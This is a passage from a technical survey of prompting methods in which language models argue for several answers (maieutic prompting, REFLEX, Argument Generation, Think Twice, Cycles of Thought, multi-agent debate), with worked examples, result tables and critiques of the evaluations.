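According to the paper's abstract, maieutic prompting achieves "up to 20% better" accuracy than other prompting methods. Its lead over the best of those methods on each dataset was between 8.7 and 10.7 points, which is still large. The 11-billion-parameter T5, which was trained on such questions, scored 77.2% on Com2Sense, 68.5% on CSQA 2.0 and 89.5% on CREAK. Maieutic prompting used only six examples and came close to T5's scores on Com2Sense and CREAK, and exceeded its score on CSQA 2.0.

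Maieutic prompting did especially well when the scoring required consistent answers. Com2Sense contains pairs of complementary statements, and its pairwise score gives credit only if both answers in a pair are right. On the test set, UnifiedQA-3B, a question-answering model trained on the task, scored 71.3% on single statements but only 51.3% on pairs. Maieutic prompting scored 75.0% and 68.7%. A model can get many single statements right while giving the same verdict on both statements in a pair, and the integrity test penalises this.

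### Where the gain came from

The result alone does not show that arguing for both sides helped, because the method also adds an integrity test, a second level of arguments, a solver and a verifier. Jung and colleagues measured how much some of the parts contribute by removing them one at a time and testing the rest of the method on the Com2Sense development set.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
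| Full method | 72.5% |
| Explanations written without an assigned side | 68.4% |
| Likelihood-based weights in place of the verifier | 65.6% |
| One level of explanations only | 61.3% |

In the last row, with only one level, the model still argued for "true" and for "false" and the solver still decided, but accuracy was no better than with chain of thought. On this test, asking for an argument for each side helped only when the model also had to argue about those arguments.

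A second round may help in two ways. It lets the model argue against a bad explanation, as it did with the claim that war always has a victor. It also saves some explanations that would otherwise be lost, because a one-level tree discards every explanation that fails the integrity test, which may leave some questions with few arguments or none. Comparing trees of different depths cannot separate these effects.

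Assigning the sides, the feature that makes maieutic prompting a method for arguing several answers, added 4.1 points. Without it, the method still beat the best rival prompting method by 6.6 points, so most of its lead did not depend on assigning sides. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that giving the model a fixed answer to argue for leads it to write explanations it would not otherwise write.

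Without the verifier, the score fell by 6.9 points and the lead over the best rival shrank to 3.8. Much of the advantage therefore came from this separate model, which judges which sentences contradict each other. It was trained on labelled sentence pairs, and none of the rival prompting methods used it. Jung and colleagues call the method fully unsupervised, which is accurate in that nothing was trained on the true/false questions, but the verifier's training relied on a great deal of human labelling from elsewhere.

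The three losses add up to 22.2 points, more than the 14.4 points by which the full method beat standard prompting, so the improvement can't be divided neatly among the method's parts. The parts evidently depend on one another. For instance, a deeper tree gives the verifier more to compare, but it helps little if the links between its statements are unreliable.

### Good explanations behind wrong answers

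The statements that the solver marks as true also serve as an explanation of the answer. Jung and colleagues had experts in natural language processing rate these explanations for 100 questions from CSQA 2.0, half of which the method had answered wrongly. Even when the answer was wrong, the raters judged 42% of the explanations entirely factual and 38% fully helpful for answering the question.

Jung and colleagues found that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer and that the explanations reasonably supported the answer labelled wrong in the dataset. This resembles the disagreements between annotators in natural language inference. But a true explanation can also accompany a plain mistake. For example, the solver could accept that Kirk commands a starship and then place him in Star Wars. Catching this error requires checking the inference as well as the facts in the explanation.

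The explanation is faithful in one respect that a chain of thought is not, because the answer is calculated from the clauses and anyone can repeat the calculation to find out which clause determined it. However, the weights come from probabilities inside GPT-3 or from the verifier's outputs, and the tree does not show why the model gave "True" a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.4.

### What the method requires

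Maieutic prompting handles only true/false questions, and its clauses depend on there being only two possible answers. A user could turn each option of a multiple-choice question into a separate true/false statement, but the original clauses would not prevent the solver from accepting two options or none.

Maieutic prompting also needs the model's probabilities. A service that returns only text cannot supply the belief weights directly. The likelihood-based consistency weights also require the probability of a given sentence under each of the two openings. The verifier removes the need for these sentence probabilities, but the belief weights still depend on the model's probabilities.

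All the results above come from one version of GPT-3, text-davinci-001. A stronger model could gain more or less from maieutic prompting. If it contradicted itself less often, most of its explanations would pass the integrity test immediately, and the tree would stop at the first level, where GPT-3 gained nothing over chain of thought. But its judgments of those explanations might also be more accurate, which would make the shallow tree more useful than it was in 2022. Measuring how much of the 2022 gain remains would require a new test that removes the same parts one by one.

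### REFLEX: asking about the inference too

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, a larger system based on the same principle. REFLEX builds on two other systems that use MAX-SAT, BeliefBank and ConCoRD. BeliefBank stored a model's answers and changed those that conflicted with hand-written rules. ConCoRD took several candidate answers to each question and used natural language inference to find a compatible set. REFLEX, like maieutic prompting, has a model generate supporting statements for each possible answer, so it does not need hand-written rules.

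Kassner and colleagues criticise maieutic prompting for never asking the model whether it accepts an inference. When prompted for a reason for "true", the model gives one, and the method adds the implication to the clauses even if the model would reject it when asked. The consistency weight partly answers this objection, since it lowers the value of explanations that would suit either side. But it measures how likely the text is, and a direct question about the inference is a better check. REFLEX prompts the model with a question of the form "Does p imply h?" and uses the model's confidence as the weight of the rule. For Kirk, the question would be whether commanding a starship implies being part of Star Wars.

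REFLEX also allows several statements to support a conclusion jointly. In one example, the model was asked whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. It accepted both answers when asked about each separately, and was more confident about the spider. Its reasons for the giraffe were that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal, and its reasons for the spider were that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent. Neither reason for the giraffe is enough alone, and maieutic prompting cannot express how they combine because it treats each explanation as sufficient.

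REFLEX adds the negation of every statement to the same network, with a clause that favors exactly one of the two being true. Maieutic prompting discards statements that fail the negation test, while REFLEX keeps them and leaves the solver to weigh the contradiction. For multiple-choice questions, a hard rule requires at least one option to be true, and a weaker rule discourages more than one. In the animal question, the solver labeled the statement that spiders give live birth as false and selected the giraffe.

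Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions, with an average of more than 350 statements per question. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, and overall accuracy did not fall. Jung and colleagues, by contrast, reported a jump in accuracy, though the two systems used different models and questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. The REFLEX results show that a solver can remove many contradictions without making the final answers more accurate. Statements can be consistent with each other and still be false, and the solver has no information about which statements are true beyond the weights it receives.

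### Later uses of solvers

Some later systems use a solver to find contradictions and leave the repair to another step. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one that translates each new answer from a model into logic and adds it to the model's earlier commitments. If the resulting set is inconsistent, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a group of commitments that cannot all be true together. In the Kirk example, all four clauses would belong to the core, because removing any one of them makes the rest compatible. The core shows where the conflict is, but without weights it doesn't indicate which clause to drop.

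MAX-SAT is also still used to choose between arguments. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise, and *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026) uses a MAX-SAT solver to choose between two candidates for that premise. The program forces the argument's target statements to be true and measures how much of the weighted evidence this violates, with a deduction for targets that the candidate entails. In one example, the correct candidate scored 0.73 and its rival 1.00, where lower is better. The method repeats the calculation over hundreds of possible sets of links because the judgments of entailment and contradiction may be wrong. Jung and colleagues had treated every link from their verifier as equally certain.

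Training can also make a model contradict itself less. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites LoCo-LMs, which are trained to assign high probability to beliefs that obey given logical rules. This approach needs no solver when the model answers a question, but it produces no tree of arguments to inspect.

### Arguments with strengths instead of truth values

MAX-SAT must assign every statement a value of true or false. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) replaced these two values with degrees. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, and may add arguments for and against those arguments. It then rates the strength of each argument between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines the ratings.

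The formula first pools each side. If the arguments for a claim have strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$, their joint strength is $1 - (1-v_1)\cdots(1-v_n)$, so two arguments of 0.5 together count as 0.75. Call the pooled support $v_s$, the pooled attack $v_a$ and the claim's own starting score $v_0$. The final score is

$$\begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s \ge v_a,\\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s. \end{cases}$$

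A score above 0.5 means "true". If the claim that Kirk is part of Star Wars starts at 0.5, the argument for it (he has a starship) has strength 0.6 and the argument against it (he belongs to Star Trek) has strength 0.8, the score falls to 0.4 and the answer is "false". Both arguments affect the result, because the size of the change depends on the difference between their strengths.

The starting score can matter more than the arguments. Freedman and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument has a strength of 0.85, the attacking argument has a strength of 0.70, and the claim ends with a score of 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, the formula would have given only 0.575. It must have started at about 0.71, which already favoured "true" before either argument was counted.

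Freedman and colleagues tested the method on claims drawn from three question sets, including one of medical questions, and report accuracy comparable to direct prompting and chain of thought. They present the ability to contest an answer as the method's main benefit. A doctor who thinks the model rated an argument too highly can lower the rating, with a predictable effect on the result, whereas an objection typed into a chat may or may not change the answer, for reasons nobody can trace. Only the calculation is predictable in this way, because the model still supplies the ratings without explanation.

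*MArgE* (2025) extends the approach to arguments from several different models, so the calculation can include an argument that one of them would never have produced. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) turns the approach into an interactive system.

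## One model argues for every option, then ranks the options or states its confidence

Maieutic prompting passes its arguments to a logic solver, so it works only on true/false questions and with models whose probabilities are available. Two simpler methods from 2024 give the arguments back to the model that wrote them. In Argument Generation, the model then picks the option with the strongest argument. In Think Twice Before Trusting, the model has already chosen an answer, and it uses the arguments to estimate how likely that answer is to be right.

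### Arguing for and against each option

In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) describe a two-step procedure called Argument Generation. Given a question with options $k_1, \dots, k_n$, the model first writes one argument for accepting each $k_i$ and one for rejecting it. It then ranks the $n$ pairs of arguments and answers with the top-ranked option. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy assume that the correct answer "should logically have the strongest argument supporting it".

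Argument Generation is expected to help most when the correct answer is unintuitive. A chain of thought tends to follow the most intuitive line of reasoning, so it may never reach the objection that would overturn the intuitive answer. If asked where to keep a loaf of bread, a model using Argument Generation would have to write that a refrigerator slows mould but speeds up staling, and then argue for and against the bread box as well.

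A second version adds implicit assumptions, the propositions that must be true for an option to follow from the question. For example, the refrigerator is the right place if mould would spoil the loaf within two days, and the bread box is right if staling would spoil it sooner. The model is supposed to choose the option whose assumptions are most likely to be true together.

The actual prompts are looser than this description. The model gets a single instruction to argue why each choice can be the answer and why it cannot, and then to "select one of the choices based on the strongest argument". The version with assumptions ends in almost the same words, so it doesn't instruct the model to choose by the plausibility of the assumptions. This may be why the two versions' scores differed by only 4.1 points on average, the smallest difference between any two prompts in the experiments.

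The model writes all the arguments in one reply, so the earlier ones can influence the later ones. It could settle on one option early and argue weakly for the rest. NILE and maieutic prompting avoid this problem by generating the arguments for different sides separately.

### Recounting the wins

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy tested nine models on nine tasks, for a total of 81 settings. The models ranged from Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion, and included OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini. One baseline was zero-shot prompting, in which the model gave only its answer. The other was chain-of-thought prompting with the instruction "Let's think about each option step by step". This instruction already directs attention to every option, so comparing against it tests whether explicitly asking the model to argue for and against each option adds anything.

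Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy report that Argument Generation beat chain of thought in 47 settings and beat both baselines in 38, counting a win if either version of the method came out ahead. Their full results table gives the following counts.

| What counts as a win | Beats chain of thought | Beats both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Either version ahead | 47 of 81 | 36 of 81 |
| Plain version ahead | 41 of 81 | 33 of 81 |
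| Version with assumptions ahead | 38 of 81 | 28 of 81 |
| Both versions ahead | 32 of 81 | 25 of 81 |

The first row confirms the 47 wins, but gives 36 wins over both baselines, or 37 if a tie counts. It also allows the method two attempts and each baseline only one. A user has to choose a version beforehand. Against chain of thought, the plain version won 41 times, lost 39 times and tied once. Each model answered with randomness switched off, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between runs. Some wins are also tiny, such as 61.67% against 61.52% for one of the 47.

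The wins are also unevenly spread over the tasks.

| Task | What it tests | Models on which the plain version beat chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| IBM-30K | Judging the quality of arguments | 9 of 9 |
| DiFair | Gender knowledge and bias | 6 of 9 |
| Formal Fallacies | Telling valid from invalid arguments | 6 of 9 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 5 of 9 |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 5 of 9 |
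| AlpacaEval | Agreement with human preferences | 4 of 9 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 3 of 9 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions with unstated steps | 2 of 9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1 of 9 |

The nine wins out of nine on IBM-30K are not surprising, since the prompt and the task are both about strong and weak arguments. One of the wins is doubtful, however, because the table lists the same four IBM-30K scores for the largest Llama model and the smallest Qwen model, which looks like a copying error.

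Some of the zero-shot scores are also odd. On Formal Fallacies, eight of the nine models scored exactly 53.20%, as would happen if each gave the same answer to every question. Both of Google's Gemma models scored 0.0% on DiFair. A method can beat such baselines just by making the model engage with the question.

The method does worst on ordinary questions with fixed options, although these seem to suit it best. Across CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the plain version beat chain of thought in only 6 of 27 settings. On CommonsenseQA, both versions scored below chain of thought on eight of the nine models, with the better version trailing by 2 to 7 points. The exception, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, gained 1.3 points over chain of thought but only matched its own zero-shot score. On StrategyQA, the version with assumptions cut the large Llama model's accuracy from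 74.67% to 45.41%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Free-answer TruthfulQA has no set options, so in Argument Generation the model first drafts candidate answers and then argues about them. Drafting candidates could improve the answers even without the arguments. GPT-4o mini graded every model's answers, including its own, and received the highest score, 91.89% with Argument Generation against 82.30% with chain of thought. If it scores its own writing too highly, that would inflate its lead over other models more than the gap between the two methods, because it wrote both sets of answers. A grading bias toward the kind of answer that follows a round of arguments would be more serious, since it would favour Argument Generation for every model.

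### Do small models gain more?

The paper's full title claims that Argument Generation can force small models to use reasoning they could not previously access. Averaged over the nine tasks, the plain version beat chain of thought by 2.9 points for the three smallest models and by just under 1 point for the two largest.

These results are weak evidence for a general claim about model size, because almost all of the gain for small models comes from Gemma 2B, which improved by 8.8 points. Qwen2 gained about two-thirds of a point and Phi-3 lost about as much. IBM-30K and DiFair account for more than 90% of Gemma 2B's improvement.

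Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy offer an explanation. They suggest that a large model can argue convincingly for a wrong option, which makes it harder to tell good arguments from bad ones, while a small model argues so poorly for wrong options that the correct one stands out. Their experiments did not measure how convincing the arguments were. For future work, they propose having a small model write the arguments and a large one rank them.

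### Over-trust and AUROC

Arguments may reveal when a model's choice is unreliable, even if they do not improve the choice. Li and colleagues use the term "over-trust" for a model's excessive confidence in its own wrong answers. Under self-consistency, a model that makes the same mistake in 28 of 30 runs appears 93% confident. Other signals of confidence include the probability a model states when asked, and whether the option it picks is consistent with the options it eliminates.

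The usual measure of such signals is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold falls. The area has a simpler meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For $m$ correct answers with confidences $c_i$ and $n$ wrong answers with confidences $w_j$,

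$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[ \mathbb{1}(c_i > w_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(c_i = w_j) \right].$$

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right. Its confidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the correct answers, and 0.85 and 0.75 in the wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, the same as for random scores, where 1 would be perfect separation. If an argument for a rival option lowers the 0.85 to 0.6, the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC rises to 0.83.

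AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that was 99% sure of every correct answer and 98% sure of every wrong one would score a perfect 1. Researchers therefore also report calibration error, for which they group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In the first version of the example, treating all the answers as one group gives an average confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.2.

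### Think Twice Before Trusting

Li and colleagues first checked whether evidence about other answers could reduce over-trust. They paired each question with a version that people had edited slightly to change the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong on at least one, so they lowered its confidence in those cases. This improved AUROC, mostly by lowering the confidence in wrong answers. Because such pairs require human editors, Li and colleagues then turned to evidence that the model could write itself.

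The resulting method works as follows.

1. The model answers the question. This answer stays fixed.
2. For each option in turn, a separate prompt asks the model to justify that option as the answer.
3. A further prompt presents the question with all the justifications and asks for the model's best guesses, with a probability for each.
4. The same prompt runs again with the justifications in reverse order. The confidence in the original answer is the average of the two probabilities it received.

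With five options, the method takes seven calls to the model, compared with the 30 that Li and colleagues used for self-consistency.

One question in the dataset asks how to repair a torn shirt. Option (a) is to pull the fabric together and sew it, and option (b) is to turn the shirt inside out first. The dataset counts (b) as correct. The model chose (a) and, when asked for probabilities without any justifications, gave it 0.7. The model's justification for (a) was that it is simple, and its justification for (b) was that sewing from the inside hides the stitches. When shown both justifications, the model gave (a) a probability of 0.6 in one order and 0.3 in the other, so its average confidence in the wrong answer fell to 0.45.

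Li and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from each of six datasets. IMDB contains film reviews and Flipkart contains product reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. HANS and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs by Bowman and colleagues, test natural language inference. CommonsenseQA tests common sense, and PIQA tests common sense about physical tasks such as mending a shirt. The table gives AUROC with GPT-3.5. The third method in the table averages the stated probabilities over five prompts with different formats and option orders, without using justifications.

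| Dataset | Agreement between chain-of-thought runs | Stated probability | Stated probability over five prompts | Think Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.756 | 0.828 | 0.877 | 0.879 |
| Flipkart | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.764 | 0.813 |
| SNLI | 0.667 | 0.636 | 0.690 | 0.779 |
| HANS | 0.594 | 0.533 | 0.719 | 0.699 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.818 | 0.694 | 0.787 | 0.835 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.879 | 0.834 |

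Think Twice did better than the plain stated probability on every dataset. Compared with the average over five prompts, it was clearly better on SNLI, Flipkart and CommonsenseQA, about the same on IMDB, and worse on HANS and PIQA. Much of the benefit can therefore come from varying the prompt, without any arguments. Adding varied prompts to the justifications raised the scores on PIQA to 0.903 and HANS to 0.745, but lowered those on SNLI and Flipkart.

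The samples are small for measuring AUROC, which depends on the wrong answers as well as the correct ones. GPT-3.5 classified 95% of the 300 film reviews correctly, so only about 15 answers were wrong, and a few of them could shift the score noticeably.

Users can withhold the answers with the lowest confidence scores. As Li and colleagues withheld more answers, up to half of the total, accuracy on the rest rose, reaching 100% on IMDB. But some over-trust remained. On HANS, the model was right 62% of the time overall and 69% of the time when its confidence exceeded 0.5.

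Results with other models were mixed. With Zhipu AI's GLM-4, Think Twice scored 0.725 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.831 for agreement between chain-of-thought runs. With Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, another method beat it on each of the three datasets, although versions of Think Twice combined with varied prompts did best on two of them. Li and colleagues found that Gemini often ignored the assigned option and explained its own prediction instead, which removes the arguments for rival answers that the method relies on.

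### Which parts matter, and in what order

Li and colleagues also tested three variations of the method, changing one part each time. In the first, they replaced the justifications with the same number of ordinary chains of thought. In the second, they showed the model one justification at a time and averaged the results. In the third, they kept all the justifications but presented them in only one order.

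| Dataset | Full method | Chains of thought instead | One justification at a time | One order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.879 | 0.724 | 0.865 | 0.759 |
| Flipkart | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.717 |
| SNLI | 0.779 | 0.671 | 0.685 | 0.706 |
| HANS | 0.699 | 0.537 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.835 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.833 |
| PIQA | 0.834 | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.804 |

The second column is the best evidence that assigning sides helps. There, the model received just as many texts about the question, but it had written them without being assigned an answer to defend, and AUROC fell on all six datasets. Assigning sides ensures that the model receives a justification for every candidate answer.

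Comparing the justifications side by side helped most on the two inference datasets, but judging them one at a time worked slightly better on PIQA. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the answers to commonsense questions are more independent of one another, so each justification can be judged alone.

The last column shows how much the order of the justifications matters. On both sets of reviews, the method with a single order did worse than asking for a probability without justifications (0.759 against 0.828 on IMDB). Adding justifications made the confidence scores less reliable until Li and colleagues averaged out the effect of order.

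In their question about removing dog hair from a couch, the model gave the dry sponge 0.7 and the damp sponge 0.3 when the argument for the dry sponge came first. When the argument for the damp sponge came first, the numbers were reversed. The average is 0.5 for each, which is a sensible confidence for two such similar options and lower than the 0.7 that the model had originally given its wrong answer. But the model reached that average by favoring the option whose argument came first. In the shirt example, too, the option with the first argument got the higher probability in both orders.

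An average of 0.5 can mean that the model rated the arguments equally good, or that it favored the same position both times. The distinction hardly matters for deciding whether to trust the answer, because an answer that depends on the order of the arguments deserves little confidence. But it matters a lot for Argument Generation, where the model has to pick a winner after a single pass through the options.

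### Cycles of Thought

A third method, from *Cycles of Thought* (Becker and Soatto, 2024), also derives confidence from several explanations, but it doesn't tell the model which answer to argue for. The model explains and answers the question five times with some randomness, and the method keeps only the explanations. For each one, the model rates how probable it is that the explanation follows from the question. The model also answers the question again with that explanation in the prompt, and the method records the probability of every option.

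If $r_n$ is the rating of explanation $e_n$, the confidence in answer $a$ to question $q$ is the weighted average

$$\hat p(a \mid q) = \sum_{n} \frac{r_n}{\sum_m r_m}\; p(a \mid q, e_n).$$

In an invented example, three explanations for the bread question have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. When each explanation is put in the prompt separately, the model gives the bread box probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, respectively. The confidence in the bread box is $(0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1)/2.0 = 0.67$. The third explanation, which favours the refrigerator, lowers the result, but less than it would with equal weights.

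Becker and Soatto call an explanation stable if it is logically consistent with the question and leads to a settled answer. The stability rating is meant to identify explanations such as "the answer is always (a)", which would make the model very sure of one option without addressing the question.

The tests used five sets of questions, covering everyday knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. With GPT-3.5, the method's average AUROC was 0.800, hardly better than the 0.789 from agreement between chain-of-thought runs. With GPT-4, the averages were 0.859 and 0.801. The GPT-4 tests used only 100 questions per set, and the model got 92% of the physics questions right, so the physics result depends on about eight wrong answers.

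Most of the benefit came from using the probabilities of all the options. Weighting the explanations by how sound the model judged them contributed little, changing AUROC by at most 0.02 on any dataset and slightly lowering it on two.

Becker and Soatto also tested their own version of Think Twice. With GPT-3.5, it had a lower AUROC than Cycles of Thought on all five sets (0.581 against 0.798 on medical questions, for example) but a better calibration error on four of them. Its AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.688, while Li and colleagues report 0.835 with the same release of GPT-3.5. Becker and Soatto worked from an earlier version of the paper, without its code. They described their result as slightly below the one reported there and suspected that the choice of questions differed. But a gap of 0.147 is large for samples of 250 and 300 questions. Either the method changed between versions of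 the paper, or it is sensitive to implementation details.

In Think Twice, the prompt supplies each option in turn and the model justifies it. Li and colleagues found that these justifications worked better than chains of thought. The benefit probably comes from covering the rival answers, since explaining an answer after choosing it did not help by itself in an experiment by Becker and Soatto. Their method worked better when the model explained before answering, with an AUROC of 0.798 against 0.743 on medical questions. When the model answered first, it explained only the answer it had chosen, so the explanations favoured that answer.

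### Does the correct option get the strongest argument?

Argument Generation answers a question correctly only if the correct option gets the strongest argument, because the top-ranked option becomes the answer. Think Twice only requires that arguments for rival answers lower confidence in wrong answers more than in correct ones, on average. In the dog hair question, the two arguments were about equally persuasive, which didn't help in choosing a sponge but was a good reason to doubt either choice. Debate depends on a related premise, that debaters on the correct side tend to persuade the judge more often.

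The accuracy of Argument Generation does not show whether the premise is true. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o mini picked the correct option out of five 80.26% of the time after arguing for and against each, and 82.47% of the time without arguments. It may have judged the arguments on their merits and found the one for the correct option strongest, or it may have known the answer from the start and declared the argument for it the winner. The accuracy of NILE's classifier likewise did not show whether it used the content of the explanations.

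Becker and Soatto come closer to a direct test. They gave GPT-3.5 correct and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, had it explain why each could be correct, and compared the two groups of explanations. The probability the model assigned to an explanation's wording was slightly higher on average for correct answers, but the groups overlapped so much that this score barely separated them. Asking the model whether an explanation followed from the question worked better, because a distinct group of explanations for wrong answers received low ratings, though many others did not. On a different dataset, asking whether an explanation was the most likely one, or whether it completely described the question, did not separate the groups.

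The premise is about how explanations rank within each question. These comparisons pool explanations from many questions, so they don't show that ranking and may understate how well the premise holds. A hard question could produce weak explanations for all its options, and the correct option could still have the best one. The pooled results do suggest that judging explanations with the model catches some bad arguments and misses many.

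Assigning a side may also make the arguments worse. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the 12th Argument mining Workshop*, two models debated which of two premises was missing from an argument. Accuracy improved when the models could revise their views in response to each other, but fell when they had to defend assigned positions, because they persisted in flawed reasoning. In Think Twice, the assigned justifications helped, perhaps because the model that wrote them could reject them afterwards.

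In a more direct test, one model would write a single argument for each option, and a second model would rank the arguments without being told which option the first model would have chosen. The second model would repeat the ranking with the arguments in several orders. If it ranked the correct option first more often than it guessed that option without the arguments, the arguments would have carried information. The test requires questions that the second model often gets wrong by itself, since otherwise it could rank the options mostly from what it already knows.

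### Confidence in reasoning models

The experiments above used models from 2023 and 2024 that answered briefly. Li and colleagues limited each reply to 200 tokens, or word pieces. Newer reasoning models write long chains of thought before every answer and may already consider several options there, so asking them to argue for each option could help less.

It is still hard to estimate how confident to be in such models' answers. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of predicting whether a model's final answer was right. It used 347,496 chains of thought from six openly available reasoning models, with about 4 to 33 billion parameters, on questions from medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. A trained classifier that read the whole chain of thought had the best AUROC,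 0.672, but a different group of methods had the best calibration.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe no method that has the model argue for every option, so their benchmark doesn't show whether Think Twice would do better. The 0.672 is not directly comparable with the 0.835 that GPT-3.5 reached on CommonsenseQA, because the questions were harder and the models were different. But it shows that longer reasoning hasn't removed the problem Think Twice was meant to solve. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that step-by-step reasoning can make a model overconfident in its conclusion, even when the logic is flawed. Having the model argue for rival answers is a natural remedy.

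The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Khanmohammadi and colleagues think repeated sampling takes too much of it when each answer can run to thousands of tokens. Think Twice would require seven further calls for a question with five options, and a reasoning model might produce a long chain of thought in each. Switching off extended reasoning and asking for shorter justifications would reduce the computation, but the arguments might be weaker. Weaker arguments could harm the confidence scores, or they could make the wrong options easier to spot, as Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suspect happens with small models. It would take an experiment to find out.

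## Multi-agent debate: copies of a model defend their own answers

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model each argue for their own answer, instead of one model arguing for every option. The best-known version, from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), works as follows.

1. Each copy receives the question separately and writes an answer with its reasoning. The copies are identical, so their answers differ only because of randomness in sampling.
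2. Each copy then receives the other copies' full replies, with a request to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
3. The second step repeats for a set number of rounds. If the copies still disagree at the end, the most frequent answer usually wins.

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. They found the copies rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that encouraged each copy to stick to its own solution made the debates longer and the final answers better.

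### One question, two rounds

One of their examples uses two copies. John arm wrestles 20 people and beats 80% of them. How many people did he lose to?

In the first round, one copy set up a correct proportion but never put the total of 20 into it. It answered 25, which is more people than John wrestled. The other copy took 20% of 20 and answered 4.

In the second round, the first copy wrote that the other solution contained a calculation error. It then did the same calculation and also answered 4. The second copy kept its answer. The debate worked, although the first copy's criticism was wrong and can't explain why its answer changed.

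The same procedure can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In another example, Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, which overstates the true number by 20%. One copy solved $1.2x = 48$ and correctly answered 40. The other took 20% off 48 and answered 38.4. In the second round, the first copy correctly pointed out that the other had misapplied the percentage, but then multiplied 48 by 0.8 and changed its answer to 38.4.

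### Who argues for which option

The copies aren't assigned sides, so an option gets an argument only if some copy chooses it. On a multiple-choice puzzle about numbers on a cube, three copies chose A, C and D, so none argued for B. All three then switched to D, the correct answer.

A new answer can still appear during revision. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Bard, a Google model, about how long a download takes if it has to restart from the beginning. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer of 160 minutes, which neither had proposed before.

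In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), one debater answers and a second is told to disagree, whatever the first has written. A judge, also a language model, can end the debate early or pick the final answer when the rounds run out. This setup guarantees an objection to the first answer, but the model still chooses which rival answer to defend.

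The design responds to what Liang and colleagues call degeneration of thought, in which a model that has settled on an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect on it. One of their puzzles is to find how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. GPT-3.5 answered 3 and repeated that answer when asked to reflect. In the debate, the opposing debater pointed out that the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, which makes 4.

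### The first results

Du and colleagues tested 100 arithmetic problems and 100 problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One copy that revises its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Three copies and a vote | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Three copies and a debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

Debate beat the vote by a large margin on arithmetic, but on GSM8K its lead was about the size of the reported margins of error. Debate also took more computation, because each copy answered at least twice. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, debate raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%. Du and colleagues left out the vote there, saying that individual responses are hard to compare, although the answers are letters that a program can count.

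Liang and colleagues wrote or collected 200 arithmetic questions whose intuitive answer is usually wrong. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right on its own, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. The researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for their experiments. If this included self-consistency, the repeated answers would have been nearly identical, so voting among them could not have helped much.

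### What a vote gains without discussion

Suppose that a question has two options, and that each of five copies independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct one. A majority vote is right if at least three copies are right, which has the probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.$$

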